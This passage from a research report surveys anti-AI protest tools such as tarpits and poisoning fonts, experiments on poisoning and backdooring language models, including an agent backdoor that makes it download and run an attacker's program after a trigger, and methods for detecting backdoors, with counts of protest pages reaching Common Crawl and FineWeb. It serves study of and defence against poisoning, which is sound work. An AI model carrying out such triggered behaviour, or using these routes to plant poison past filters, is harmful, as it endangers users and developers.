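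MacWright (2026), in *Sans AI*, examined the product and found a browser extension with three modes, two of which don't use a font. The social media mode reverses the letters of each word, replaces some with lookalikes from another alphabet and scatters invisible characters among them, then adds codes that make the browser display the word the right way round. These steps are mechanical, so a developer could probably reverse them with a short cleaning program. MacWright calls the product "mostly marketing bluster" and recalls Sans Forgetica, an earlier RMIT font that was supposed to help people remember what they read but, according to later research, did not improve their memory.

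Decoy Font targets AI systems that read text from images. Each letter combines a thin outline of one character with the blurred shape of another, according to Mixfont's *Decoy Font* page. Up close the outlines spell a decoy message, and from further away the blurred shapes spell the real one. A chatbot that reads the outlines gets false text, but a crawler that copies the page's code gets the words the writer typed. Casual tests suggest that the font doesn't work very well (Dugnutt, 2026, *Decoy is an ambigious font that "hides" from AI*).

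### Crawling, training and live retrieval

These tools can affect AI companies at three stages: when a crawler collects pages, when a model trains on them, and when a chatbot opens a page to answer a question (live retrieval). Zhang and colleagues assign tarpits to the first stage and data poisoning to the second. The other entries below follow from how each tool works.

| Tool | Crawling | Training | Live retrieval |
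|---|---|---|---|
| Nepenthes | Main target | Possible side effect, which its author welcomes | Nonsense, if the chatbot follows a link into the maze |
| Iocaine | Main target | Little effect, since the pages have no articles | Junk, if the site treats the chatbot as a crawler |
| AI Labyrinth | Main target | Little harm, since the facts are true | Irrelevant facts, if the chatbot enters the maze |
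| Poison Fountain | Little effect | Main target | False text or code, if the site forwards the request |
| ShieldFont | No effect | Main target | Altered sentences, if the chatbot reads the page's code |
| Sans AI | No effect | Main target | Scrambled words, unless the software restores them |
| Decoy Font | No effect | Little effect on text from page code | Decoy text, if the chatbot reads an image of the page |

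A server can't always tell why a program is requesting a page, so a site that sends false text to every program run by an AI company may also send it to a chatbot whose user has just asked about that site. That one page could immediately make the chatbot's answer wrong, whereas in training it would be one page among billions.

### What does bad text do to a model?

Zhang and colleagues did not train any models on the output they collected, so the harm it does is unknown. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) provide the closest evidence in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*. They trained language models from scratch on ordinary web text mixed with junk. The models were small by current standards, with between 135 million and 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. The junk was random characters in some runs and French replies to a user's message in others,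 which they call language switching.

They compared each model with a twin that had the same design and training schedule but only clean data. Their yardstick was perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. They define the damage as

Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of the clean model) − 1

with both models tested on clean text. If the clean model scores 20 and the poisoned one 21, Δ is 0.05, or 5%. Across the runs, the damage roughly followed a power law:

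Δ ≈ C · εᵃ

Here ε (epsilon) is the share of junk in the training data, C is a constant and the exponent a determines how fast the damage grows. Doubling the share of junk doubles the damage if a is 1 and quadruples it if a is 2. If a is 2, cutting the share to a hundredth cuts the damage to a ten-thousandth.

By a simple argument, the exponent should be 2. Clean training ends where the model's error is lowest, and a little junk moves the model away from that point by a distance proportional to ε. Near a smooth minimum, error grows with the square of that distance, so the damage grows with ε².

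The fitted exponents were not whole numbers. They started near 1, then fell during training in smaller models and rose in larger ones, so a small share of junk did less than proportional harm in the larger models.

Halder and colleagues explain this by the rare material in the data. As training continues, a model learns more of the rare patterns, but junk also gains influence there because there is little clean data to outweigh it. Let τ (tau) be how far training has reached into this rare material. The error from what the model has yet to learn shrinks as τ^(−β), and the error from the junk grows as ε·τ^γ, where β (beta) and γ (gamma) are positive constants. The two errors are equal when τ = ε^(−1/(β+γ)), where each is ε^(β/(β+γ)). Damage scales with the square of the error, so it scales as ε^(2β/(β+γ)). If β and γ are equal, the exponent is 1.

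In a simplified model with an exact solution, the exponent also depended on the amount of clean data per feature. In one case it was 1 with plentiful clean data and 0.5 with only a few clean examples per feature. Cutting the junk to a hundredth would then reduce the damage a hundredfold when clean data was plentiful, but only tenfold when it was scarce. This resembles Nightshade's advantage with rare concepts, which have few clean pictures to counteract the poisoned ones.

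For tarpits, the theory mostly shows how much junk a protest would need. A typical Nepenthes page has about 850 characters, or a little over 200 tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. The largest model in the experiments was trained on 39.9 billion tokens, so about 2 million such pages would have to get in for junk to make up 1% of its training data. Reaching 1% of a 10-trillion-token training set would take nearly 500 million pages.

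The experiments differ from real protest poisoning in ways that could make them understate or overstate its effect. All the junk followed a fixed trigger in the user's message, so a model could learn to produce junk only after that trigger. Tarpit text has no trigger, so it might do more damage to ordinary writing at the same share. On the other hand, the researchers used larger shares of junk than backdoor studies do, and they warn that the power law may not hold for very small shares. They also present the link between their solvable model and real training as a hypothesis.

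The effect of Poison Fountain's errors is even harder to judge by perplexity. Every defect that the auditors confirmed appeared only once in the 2,000 documents, so a model would rarely be trained on the same false fact twice. Repeated kinds of mistake, such as reversed conditions in code, might still lead it to make similar mistakes. It could do so while predicting ordinary text almost as well as before, so its perplexity would barely change. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to train matched models with and without Poison Fountain's output and then test the code that the models write.

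## How do malicious backdoors enter training data, and how are they found?

Researchers have trained matched models with and without backdoor poison, but they added the poisoned documents directly to the training data, whereas a real attacker would first have to find a way to get them in.

### Routes into web data

A large image dataset usually consists of captions and web addresses, and each developer who uses it downloads the pictures from those addresses. If a domain's registration expires, whoever buys the domain controls what its old addresses deliver. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attacker could have gained control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned pictures, by buying expired domains that the dataset still listed (recounted in *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026).

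An attacker might need to poison only a tiny share of the training data. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which poisoning 0.01% of the training pairs was enough to plant a reliable backdoor in CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions and forms part of many larger systems.

Text datasets often include Wikipedia, which anyone can edit. Carlini's group estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. According to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, manipulating that share would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, an open training set for language models. Both figures are estimates of what an attacker could have done, not records of attacks.

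An attacker can also publish text on the open web and wait for a crawler to collect it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study from the same year that found planted text can enter realistic web-crawl pipelines.

Backdoors can also enter training data or models without going through public pages. Crowd workers or another AI model often label training pictures, and they can corrupt a dataset through the labels alone. A company that builds on a ready-made model from a public repository inherits any backdoor in it, and usually cannot see the original training data.

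### The 250-document result

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether an attacker needs more poisoned documents as models and datasets grow. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set.

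The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The team measured this by the rise in the perplexity of the model's output. A rise of 50 already meant visibly broken text. With 250 documents, perplexity had risen by more than 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed.

Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest one. The attack worked about equally well on both, even though the share was more than twenty times smaller for the largest model. This is probably because clean data hardly ever contains the trigger, whereas it often contains the everyday words that Nightshade targets.

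The team found the same pattern with other behaviours. In one experiment, a 6.9-billion-parameter model learned to switch from English to German after the trigger, and success again depended on the number of poisoned samples. In another, the team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

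The figure of 250 documents applies to a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish, in models of up to 13 billion parameters, measured directly after pretraining. The team did not test whether the backdoor survives the realistic further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In the language-switching experiment, continued training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. More complex behaviour may need more documents. The team put the documents directly into the training set, so the experiment did not measure how many of them a curation pipeline would have kept.

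### A backdoor that runs commands

In October 2026, Hu and colleagues published a test that included the later training and used a more harmful behaviour. They tested agents, which are models that carry out a user's task by running commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program.

The team pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into a command-line agent, through the usual sequence of worked examples, preference training and reinforcement learning. One kind of trigger they tried was ordinary text that can occur in a user's own request, and the other was a rare string that an attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The table shows the share of test prompts on which the finished agent issued the malicious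 command at least once in 32 tries.

| Model size | Ordinary text as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The 92.7% figure is the chance that the agent issues the command at least once in 32 tries, not the chance that a single request goes wrong. An agent that issued the command on a random 8% of tries would also score about 93%. Hu and colleagues argue that the measure is justified because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success, which is fair for judging the danger.

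Ordinary testing would not have exposed the backdoor. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, against 58.3% for the clean model. Without the trigger, the finished agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples.

The team also lowered the poison rate for the largest model, using the rare string and one training run per rate. The success rate was 20.0% at a poison rate of 0.1%, 0.8% at 0.01% and 1.4% at 0.0005%. Hu and colleagues attribute the rise at the lowest poison rate to noise. Some of the backdoor survived at 0.0005%, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

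At that lowest rate, the training set contained 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number in the gibberish experiment. If the average document length was the same at every rate, the 0.1% rate behind the 92.7% result required about 500,000 poisoned documents. The two studies together therefore don't show that 250 documents can take over an agent. Success rose with model size for both triggers, so larger models could be more vulnerable, but nobody has tested this at the scale of a commercial model.

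### Outliers in a model's internal representations

Developers can search for poisoned examples in the data or for a backdoor in the finished model. Most research is on the finished model. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, most of them for images, and found that nearly 60% of the defences work after training and fewer than 5% before it.

Outlier detection is one of the oldest ways to find poisoned examples in training data. The developer trains a model on the suspect dataset, runs every training example through it and records each one's position in feature space. The developer then uses software to find examples within each class that lie apart from the others or form a small, separate cluster, deletes them and trains a new model on the rest. The method requires no clean reference data and no knowledge of the trigger.

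The drawback is that the model doing the checking has already been trained on the poisoned data. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, measured how much this matters using an attack that alters only labels. They tested it on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. Changing 3% of the labels made a model misclassify 99.7% of the triggered pictures from one class.

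Their check scores each picture by the fraction of its nearest neighbours in feature space that have a different label, so a picture with 15 such neighbours out of 20 scores 0.75. They evaluated the check by AUROC, the probability that a random poisoned example scores higher than a random clean one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

In a test with dogs and cats, the check scored 0.546 in the poisoned model's feature space, hardly better than guessing. It scored 0.967 with DINOv2, a public image encoder trained without the labels. When Dey and Islam trained the original network on clean labels, the same check scored 0.995, so the poison had caused most of the failure.

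Deleting suspicious examples also removes clean data. SPECTRE, an established outlier method, stopped one version of the attack by deleting 20% of every class. A different check on DINOv2 features deleted 6% and produced a more accurate model with lower attack success. But on three harder pairs of classes, about a quarter of the attack survived that check. A high AUROC was a poor guide to safety. One rival method ranked the examples better on two of the four pairs, but it left 2.6 times as much attack success after retraining in the test with dogs and cats.

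Abad and colleagues got worse results in a broader comparison of 15 defences against five attacks, with nearly 2,800 successful runs. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, attacks against the outlier method called spectral signatures succeeded 41.4% of the time on average when 0.5% of the data was poisoned, and 95.3% when 20% was. On ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs, most defences either left the backdoor working or ruined the model's accuracy. The team used each method's default settings, so careful tuning might have improved some results.

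### Image-text pairs with few close neighbours

Outlier methods for classifiers often rely on class labels, which captioned web pictures don't have. Huang and colleagues developed a search that doesn't need labels. They train a CLIP model on the suspect data, draw random batches of 1,024 pictures and examine how crowded the feature space is around each picture.

In one version, the software measures d, the distance from a picture to its 16th-nearest neighbour in the batch. It does the same for each of those 16 neighbours and calculates

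score(q) = average of d(q) ÷ d(o) over the 16 neighbours o

where q is the picture under examination. In a uniformly crowded region the distances are similar and the score is about 1. If d is 0.6 for the picture and 0.2 for each of its neighbours, the score is 3, and the picture is suspicious.

Poisoned pictures share a trigger, so CLIP places them close together and far from ordinary pictures. In the full dataset, their nearest neighbours would be other poisoned pictures. But if only 0.01% of the data is poisoned, a poisoned picture has about a 90% chance of being the only one in its batch, and its nearest neighbours there are then distant clean pictures. Using few poisoned examples helps an attacker in other ways, but it makes each one easier to spot within a batch.

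When CLIP used ResNet-50, a common image encoder, AUROC ranged from 0.97 to nearly 1 across ten attacks. With another encoder, ViT-B/16, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.99. The lowest result for each encoder came from an attack that put the trigger only on pictures whose captions already named the target, so picture and caption still matched. A developer can use ResNet-50 for the search and then train any other encoder on the cleaned data.

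The search took 15 minutes on four graphics processors for the 2.3 million pairs the team could still download from CC3M, a web dataset. Training the CLIP model beforehand took about 100 processor-hours. Deleting the most suspicious 10% of pairs and retraining cut the attack's success rate below 1% for most triggers, with little loss of accuracy.

Even so, nearly all the deleted pairs were harmless. At a poison rate of 0.01%, the dataset contains about 230 poisoned pairs, while a 10% cut removes 230,000. For the simplest trigger, a 1% cut was enough, but that still removes about 100 pairs for each poisoned one. Many of the false positives were no loss, such as placeholder pictures with the message that an image was no longer available.

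The search also found a backdoor that nobody appears to have planted, so detecting a working backdoor does not prove that there was an attacker. CC3M contains 798 similar pictures with the same caption about a birthday cake with number-shaped candles. From a public CLIP model trained on a larger dataset, Huang and colleagues recovered a pattern that made the model classify 98.9% of unrelated test pictures as the cake.

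### Comparison with verified examples

A developer who has some examples known to be clean can compare the rest of the data with them. Existing methods need between 100 and 10,000 verified examples and depend on the verification being correct. Han and colleagues cite tests of five such methods, all of which collapsed when less than 1% of the supposedly clean set was poisoned. In the same research, 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of the poisoned pictures with correct labels and subtle alterations.

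*SAGE*, the method that Han and colleagues propose, uses far fewer examples but includes poisoned ones. The standard version for CIFAR-10 has 22 verified pictures, two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. An encoder trained on a separate dataset places all pictures in feature space. The software then estimates the probability that a picture is poisoned by a weighted vote:

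P = Σ g·exp(τs) ÷ Σ exp(τs)

Both sums run over the verified pictures. For each verified picture, s is its similarity to the picture being examined, and g is 1 if it is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The parameter τ (tau) determines how strongly the closest matches dominate. The software deletes the examined picture if P is at least 0.5. With 20 clean verified pictures and two poisoned ones, the poisoned ones must on average weigh at least ten times as much as the clean ones to reach that threshold.

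*SAGE* found at least 480 of 500 poisoned pictures in attacks designed to make a model misclassify one particular picture. It deleted no more than 2% of the dataset, though between 35% and 51% of the deleted pictures were harmless. It did less well against four backdoor attacks, reducing their success rates from about 90% or more to between 13% and 46%. A competing method reduced all four rates further, but its models' accuracy on clean pictures dropped to around 50%.

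*SAGE* also needs two confirmed examples of the attack it is looking for. A developer might have them after an incident, but not when checking a dataset that nobody has reason to suspect.

Meta-Sift instead automatically selects a subset of the data that is probably clean. Its results vary so much that they are a poor guide to how it would do on a new dataset. In the comparison by Abad and colleagues, it was the only defence that worked on ImageNet-1K, with attack success of 1% or less and accuracy of roughly 66% to 80%. On CIFAR-100, the resulting models were only about 12% accurate. Han and colleagues found that it caught at most 105 of 500 poisoned images on CIFAR-10.

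These tests all used images. For language models, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that poisoned fine-tuning data could survive strong dataset-level filters.

### Reconstructing the trigger

If the poison gets past the data checks, a developer can still examine the trained model. Trigger reconstruction uses the model to search for an input that activates the backdoor. For an image classifier, this is typically a search for a small pattern that makes the model assign many different pictures to the same class.

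This was arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence community's research agency started in 2020 to find backdoors in finished models. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) add in the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, that the approach takes a lot of computing. How well it works also depends on the type of trigger. When Abad and colleagues tried three such detectors on backdoored image models, the detectors found simple visible patches but missed Narcissus, an attack that leaves the labels correct.

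There are far more possible text triggers than anyone can test, and Reese and colleagues call traditional detection methods computationally infeasible for today's large language models. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), published less than two weeks after their report, describes a way to shorten the search. The method relies on the fact that language models memorise some of their training data, and backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned data especially well.

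Microsoft's scanner prompts the model with the special markers that normally structure a conversation. The model often responds with fragments of its poisoned training data, including the trigger. The scanner extracts recurring strings from this output and tests each one in ordinary prompts. It then lists the likely triggers, ranked by three signs: the model attends to the string almost independently of the rest of the prompt, its answers become much less varied, and incomplete versions of the string have the same effect.

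The scanner requires no further training and no knowledge of what the backdoor does, but it needs the model's weights, so customers of a closed model can't use it. Microsoft tested it on models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-response backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With a sample that small, a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have about a one-in-four chance of raising no false alarms.

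The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. It reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code. It may also miss triggers that depend on context. The agent backdoor of Hu and colleagues would be an interesting test, because its response is a fixed command but its most effective trigger is a family of ordinary strings.

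### Testing the finished model

Some methods look for signs of a backdoor without trying to recover the trigger. One such method, weight analysis, compares statistics of a model's parameters with those of reference models. It is fast because it doesn't require running the model. In TrojAI, it worked best on small models when reference sets were available, and it did worse on large ones, where the backdoor's statistical trace became too faint.

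Other detection methods test the model's behaviour. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* benchmarks these methods. Some could detect that a model was poisoned, but none reliably found the backdoor. They tended to find jailbreaks instead, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training whether or not it has been poisoned.

*ToxScreen* (2026) examines six language models with planted backdoors. Trying every token in a model's vocabulary recovered single-token triggers, but it also returned many other strings that produced the harmful behaviour, and success rates alone did not distinguish these from the trigger. An investigator with these results can tell that the model has weaknesses, but not whether an attacker planted one.

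A search for a backdoor's trigger can also come close without succeeding. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the search's top-ranked group of strings was closely related to a known trigger, yet none of them activated the backdoor. Those strings would give an investigator a lead, but the model would have passed a test that looked only for bad output.

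Monitoring the model's internal activity during use is more promising, at least in controlled tests. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites simple probes, some built without knowledge of the trigger, that detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave with an AUROC above 0.99. These probes can raise an alarm only after the trigger appears, so they can stop an attack in progress but can't show in advance that a model is free of backdoors.

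Recognising a trigger inside a model is also easier than disabling it. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched language after a trigger. Some internal features responded reliably to the trigger, but turning them off rarely stopped the switch. Turning off other features, in the stream that carries information between the model's layers, could stop it.

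Reese and colleagues consider completely removing a backdoor an unsolved problem. The methods in TrojAI could weaken a backdoor, but a defender could not be sure that nothing remained. Models can also acquire similar weaknesses, called "natural" backdoors, from data that nobody has tampered with, for example by learning to associate cows with grass. Attackers may be able to exploit these too, and tracing the data to its source would not identify a culprit.

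## How much protest material reaches training data?

The backdoor experiments began with poisoned documents already in the training set. Most published figures about protest material measure a much earlier stage, such as how many people have downloaded a tool, so they are a poor guide to what a model trains on.

Five quantities are easy to confuse: tool downloads, items published, items crawled, items kept after filtering, and items that change a model. Suppose an artist downloads Nightshade and posts six pictures treated with it. A crawler collects four of them, and a developer's filters keep two, neither of which changes the model.

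The only published totals for image tools are download counts. Researchers have traced the output of a few text tools into a released training set, but they have not trained a model on the material they found.

### Downloads of Glaze and Nightshade

Nightshade reached 250,000 downloads within five days of its release in January 2024, according to a news report that Zhang and colleagues cite. By June 2025, Glaze and Nightshade together had passed 8.8 million downloads, according to a Technical University of Darmstadt press release (Paradowski 2025, in *Light in the darkness*).

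The University of Cambridge gives "almost nine million", and the project page of LightShed, a method for removing both tools' perturbations, also gives 8.8 million. All three pages come from the same research team, so they count as a single source. No newer total appears to be public, and the University of Chicago doesn't give one on the tools' home page.

Download counts can overstate or understate the number of treated pictures. An artist who reinstalls Glaze for each new version may add several downloads, and someone who tries the program once and finds it too slow adds a download but no pictures. But an illustrator who treats a portfolio of 300 pictures may have downloaded the program only once, and artists who use WebGlaze, which runs in a web browser, don't need to download anything.

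Glaze's developers can't say how many pictures have been treated either. They designed the desktop program to run offline, and according to the University of Chicago it contacts their servers only to check for updates. WebGlaze sends pictures to a university server, but the server deletes the original and the treated copy as soon as it has emailed the result. The developers describe WebGlaze as invitation-only, with daily and weekly limits for each user, and give no total for the pictures it has processed.

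A rough calculation shows how little the download figure settles. If one download in ten led to a single published picture, 8.8 million downloads would mean 880,000 pictures. If every download led to ten, they would mean 88 million. In a collection the size of LAION, with 5 billion pictures, the first number would be about 0.02% and the second about 1.8%. (LAION itself is older than Glaze, so it contains no pictures treated with either tool.)

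### Cloaked pictures online

No published study appears to have counted cloaked pictures on an art platform or in an image dataset. The closest study, *At the edge of a generative cultural precipice* (Porres and Gomez-Villa, 2024), counted uploads from January 2021 to October 2023 by a sample of 250 artists with more than 2,000 followers on ArtStation and DeviantArt. It also used a dataset of about 5 million pictures from Danbooru, an anime site. Uploads fell on ArtStation and rose on DeviantArt. The paper describes Glaze and Nightshade as "becoming more common each day", but its counts don't distinguish cloaked pictures from ordinary ones.

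Porres and Gomez-Villa also report that established artists were posting less, which they attribute partly to fear of AI training. Posting less would be a less visible form of protest, but the evidence for it is weak. They count artists as established if they uploaded something before January 2022 and as newcomers if they started later. The first group can only lose members over time and the second starts from zero, so some of the decline among established artists and some of the rise among newcomers would appear even if AI had changed nobody's behaviour.

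The art platform Cara would be a good place to look for cloaked pictures. It has 1.5 million registered users, many of whom presumably joined because it opposes AI training, and it tags its pages to ask crawlers not to take images for AI. *Singapore photographer fights AI art scraping threats* (Nanda, 2026) reports that someone copied more than 12 million pictures from the site anyway in August 2026. The scraper later apologised and deleted the collection, but a copycat scraped Cara again and put the results on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. They were still there in late August. A third scraper followed within days.

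Nobody has reported how many of these pictures were cloaked. Researchers at the University of Cambridge and elsewhere have built software that can recognise cloaked pictures, so a count is possible in principle. Running it on the Hugging Face copy would mean using pictures copied without consent, but Cara could check the files on its own servers. Cara's artists are unusually protective of their work, though, so the share of cloaked pictures across the whole web is probably much lower.

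The Cara case also shows that a picture can reach AI developers without passing through a large company's crawler. The second scraper had no previous experience and used AI tools for the job. If other people start building datasets from art platforms this way, cloaked pictures could be common in some smaller collections even if they are rare in web-wide ones.

### What the Reddit counts measure

Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of adoption in 931,640 Reddit posts from 25 communities, written between November 2022 and June 2026. They searched for 46 known tools and actions, which narrowed the set to 23,913 posts. They then used a language model to identify 3,312 posts that described an action against AI, or 0.36% of all the posts. People who checked a sample mostly agreed with the model's choices.

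This count of "actions" includes any post that proposed, shared or announced an action, asked how to use a tool, or discussed one in some depth, even if the writer had not acted. In the anti-AI communities, 59% of the posts about image cloaking, data poisoning and tarpits only discussed the tools. Another 31% recommended using one, and 7.5% gave instructions.

Only 151 of the 3,312 actions (4.6%) involved data poisoning, or about one Reddit post in 6,200. But the language model classified most posts about Nightshade as image cloaking. If all 465 mentions of Nightshade counted as poisoning, the share would rise to at most about 19%.

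The total of 3,312 is also too low, because the keyword search missed most actions that don't involve a named tool. A check of the leftover posts showed that the search had found nearly all the posts about image cloaking and tarpits but only about 9% of those about opting out of AI training.

A smaller count by Zhang and colleagues is more informative about actual use. They examined 465 threads about nine tools, including the comments, and found 108 that announced a release and only 57 in which somebody claimed to have deployed a tool. Some of those 57 may not involve poisoning, because the nine tools include GPTZero, which detects AI-written text. The researchers did not check whether the claims were true.

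Reddit users also disagree about whether the text and code from these tools pass the filters and reach training data. Among 43 threads with testable claims about this output, users in 11 asserted that it passes the filters, and users in 16 expected the filters to remove it. Users in four threads doubted that it reaches training data at all, and in one thread they asserted that it does.

Refusing crawlers is much more common than feeding them junk. Zhang and colleagues cite a study which found that more than 28% of the most important and actively maintained sources in C4, a widely used text dataset, became fully off limits to crawlers between 2023 and 2024. Protest may therefore have changed training data more by withholding material than by adding it.

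### Text that reached Common Crawl

AI companies' crawlers leave no public record, so Zhang and colleagues searched Common Crawl instead. They collected 173 web addresses from Reddit posts and kept the eight that community members said served generated text or code to the public. They downloaded every archived page from these sites and checked that each contained a tool's output.

Three of the eight sites had such pages in the monthly crawls from January to June 2026. In the table, a capture is one stored copy of one web address, and the last column leaves out repeats of the same text.

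| Site | Captures | Distinct documents |
|---|---|---|
| Nepenthes maze | 511 | 495 |
| Self-built tarpit on a blog | 179 | 55 |
| Poison Fountain feed | 14 | 14 |
| Five other sites | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 704 | 564 |

The self-built tarpit reuses a small pool of pages, one of which appeared under 13 addresses. Nepenthes and Poison Fountain rarely repeat content, so a crawler that visits them more often collects more distinct documents.

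The other five sites failed for mundane reasons. One blocked AI crawlers, another returned only a message that the visitor had made too many requests, and a third served ordinary blog posts. A fourth assembled its text in the visitor's browser, so Common Crawl stored the page without the text. Common Crawl had no record of the fifth, an independent site that relayed Poison Fountain.

All three sites with captures belong to the developers of the tools. The 564 documents therefore show that a crawler will store this kind of output, but they provide almost no evidence of how many other people use the tools. The study found no page in Common Crawl from an independent website that relayed Poison Fountain.

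A developer's own site is also unusually easy to crawl. Poison Fountain's feed returns generated content for every address, including the one where crawlers look for robots.txt. The Nepenthes site's crawling rules exclude only its download folders, which leaves the maze open to crawlers. An ordinary site owner who wants to trap only crawlers that ignore robots.txt might use that file to disallow the whole maze. Crawlers that obey would then store none of its pages, while the others could collect thousands.

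The count is also incomplete. Zhang and colleagues checked two sites run by the developer of Iocaine, which host the program's documentation and code. Common Crawl held 4,353 distinct junk documents from these sites, nearly eight times the number from the three sites in the table. The original search missed them because no Reddit post in the study gave their addresses. The archive could also contain other tarpits that nobody has announced.

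Poison Fountain's pages would be especially hard to find without an address. Its server generates new text for each request, so nobody can search the archive for copies of a known document.

### The share of all crawled pages

To turn the captures into a share, they have to be divided by the size of the six crawls. Common Crawl announced 2.3 billion pages for January 2026, 2.1 billion for February, 1.97 billion for March, 2.19 billion for April, 2.16 billion for May and 2.10 billion for June. The total is about 12.82 billion, so the share is

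704 ÷ 12,820,000,000 ≈ 0.000000055

or about one page in 18 million. Captures are the right number to use here, since the crawls also visit many of the same addresses month after month. Only 479 million of June's 2.10 billion pages came from addresses that were new to the archive, according to Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026).

The Iocaine documents and the 564 others total 4,917. If they all come from the same six crawls, that is about one for every 2.6 million pages. For junk to make up 1% of the pages, Common Crawl would have to store about 128 million junk pages, some 26,000 times the known total. Even if undiscovered tarpits make the true share much higher, it could still be tiny.

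These shares apply to web text. Training sets for code usually draw on public code repositories instead. Ten of the 14 captured Poison Fountain documents were code, which would reach a dataset such as the one used for StarCoder2, an open code-writing model, only if somebody uploaded it to a repository. A program called Slopinator automates such uploads to GitHub, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure how much poisoned code GitHub contains.

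### One page in FineWeb

A page in Common Crawl may not reach a training set. FineWeb, a large public dataset for training language models, contains the Common Crawl pages that remain after filtering. At the time of the study, it covered crawls up to June 2025. The Nepenthes maze was the only one of the three captured sites with pages in Common Crawl by that month. It had 53 pages, spread over four crawls.

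Zhang and colleagues searched more than 443 million FineWeb documents from two of these crawls. The two crawls had captured 36 pages of the maze, and one of those pages was in FineWeb. Its timestamp matched the archived copy's to the second, so it is almost certainly the same page. FineWeb's language filter had rated the page's nonsense text as English with 98.5% confidence.

One page out of 36 is close to what the team expected, because their reconstruction of FineWeb's filters kept 3% of the archived maze pages, but the sample is too small to show more than rough agreement. At the same rate, the 17 pages in the two crawls the team did not search would probably add at most one more.

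### How published volume shrinks

A study of a different kind of web text gives a more detailed picture of the losses. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much of the text that an outsider posts in comment sections would end up in a language model's training data. Their method, HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities:

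P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

P(injectable) is the chance that a page has a comment section. P(captured) is the chance that a comment on such a page remains after software extracts the page's text. P(not filtered) is the chance that the extracted page passes the filters. Each probability applies only to the pages that passed the previous step.

The team scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl and found comment systems on 3.4% of them. To avoid posting anything on real websites, they replaced comments in the stored copies with short questions and answers, about 38 words per pair. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of these, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed all the filters. The result is

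0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The next table applies these rates to a million crawled pages, with the filtering stage split into its three steps.

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1,000,000 |
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| The page passes rules of thumb about quality | 28.8% | 7,000 |
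| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| The page passes a trained quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The planted text itself caused few of these losses. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, only slightly more often than the altered pages, and Graf and colleagues found that replacing the comments had no significant effect. The filters mainly discard pages that are repetitive, badly formed or not in English, whatever their comments contain.

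The 0.13% is probably too high for real comments. The calculation starts with pages that Common Crawl has already stored, so it leaves out pages that no crawler visits. The comments existed only in the researchers' copies, so no moderator or spam filter could delete them. The 3.4% also includes every page with a recognisable comment system, although some of these systems require an account to post.

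The 0.13% estimate is also for comments, so it would be wrong to apply it to the number of published tarpit pages. A tarpit's owner controls the whole site and doesn't need a comment section, which makes the first factor 1. The other two factors would also change. A comment on someone else's page can get through the filters because the rest of the page is good, whereas a tarpit page has to pass on its own text. Without the first factor, the estimate would be about 4%. That happens to be close to the 3% for Nepenthes pages, but the two studies used different filters and very different text.

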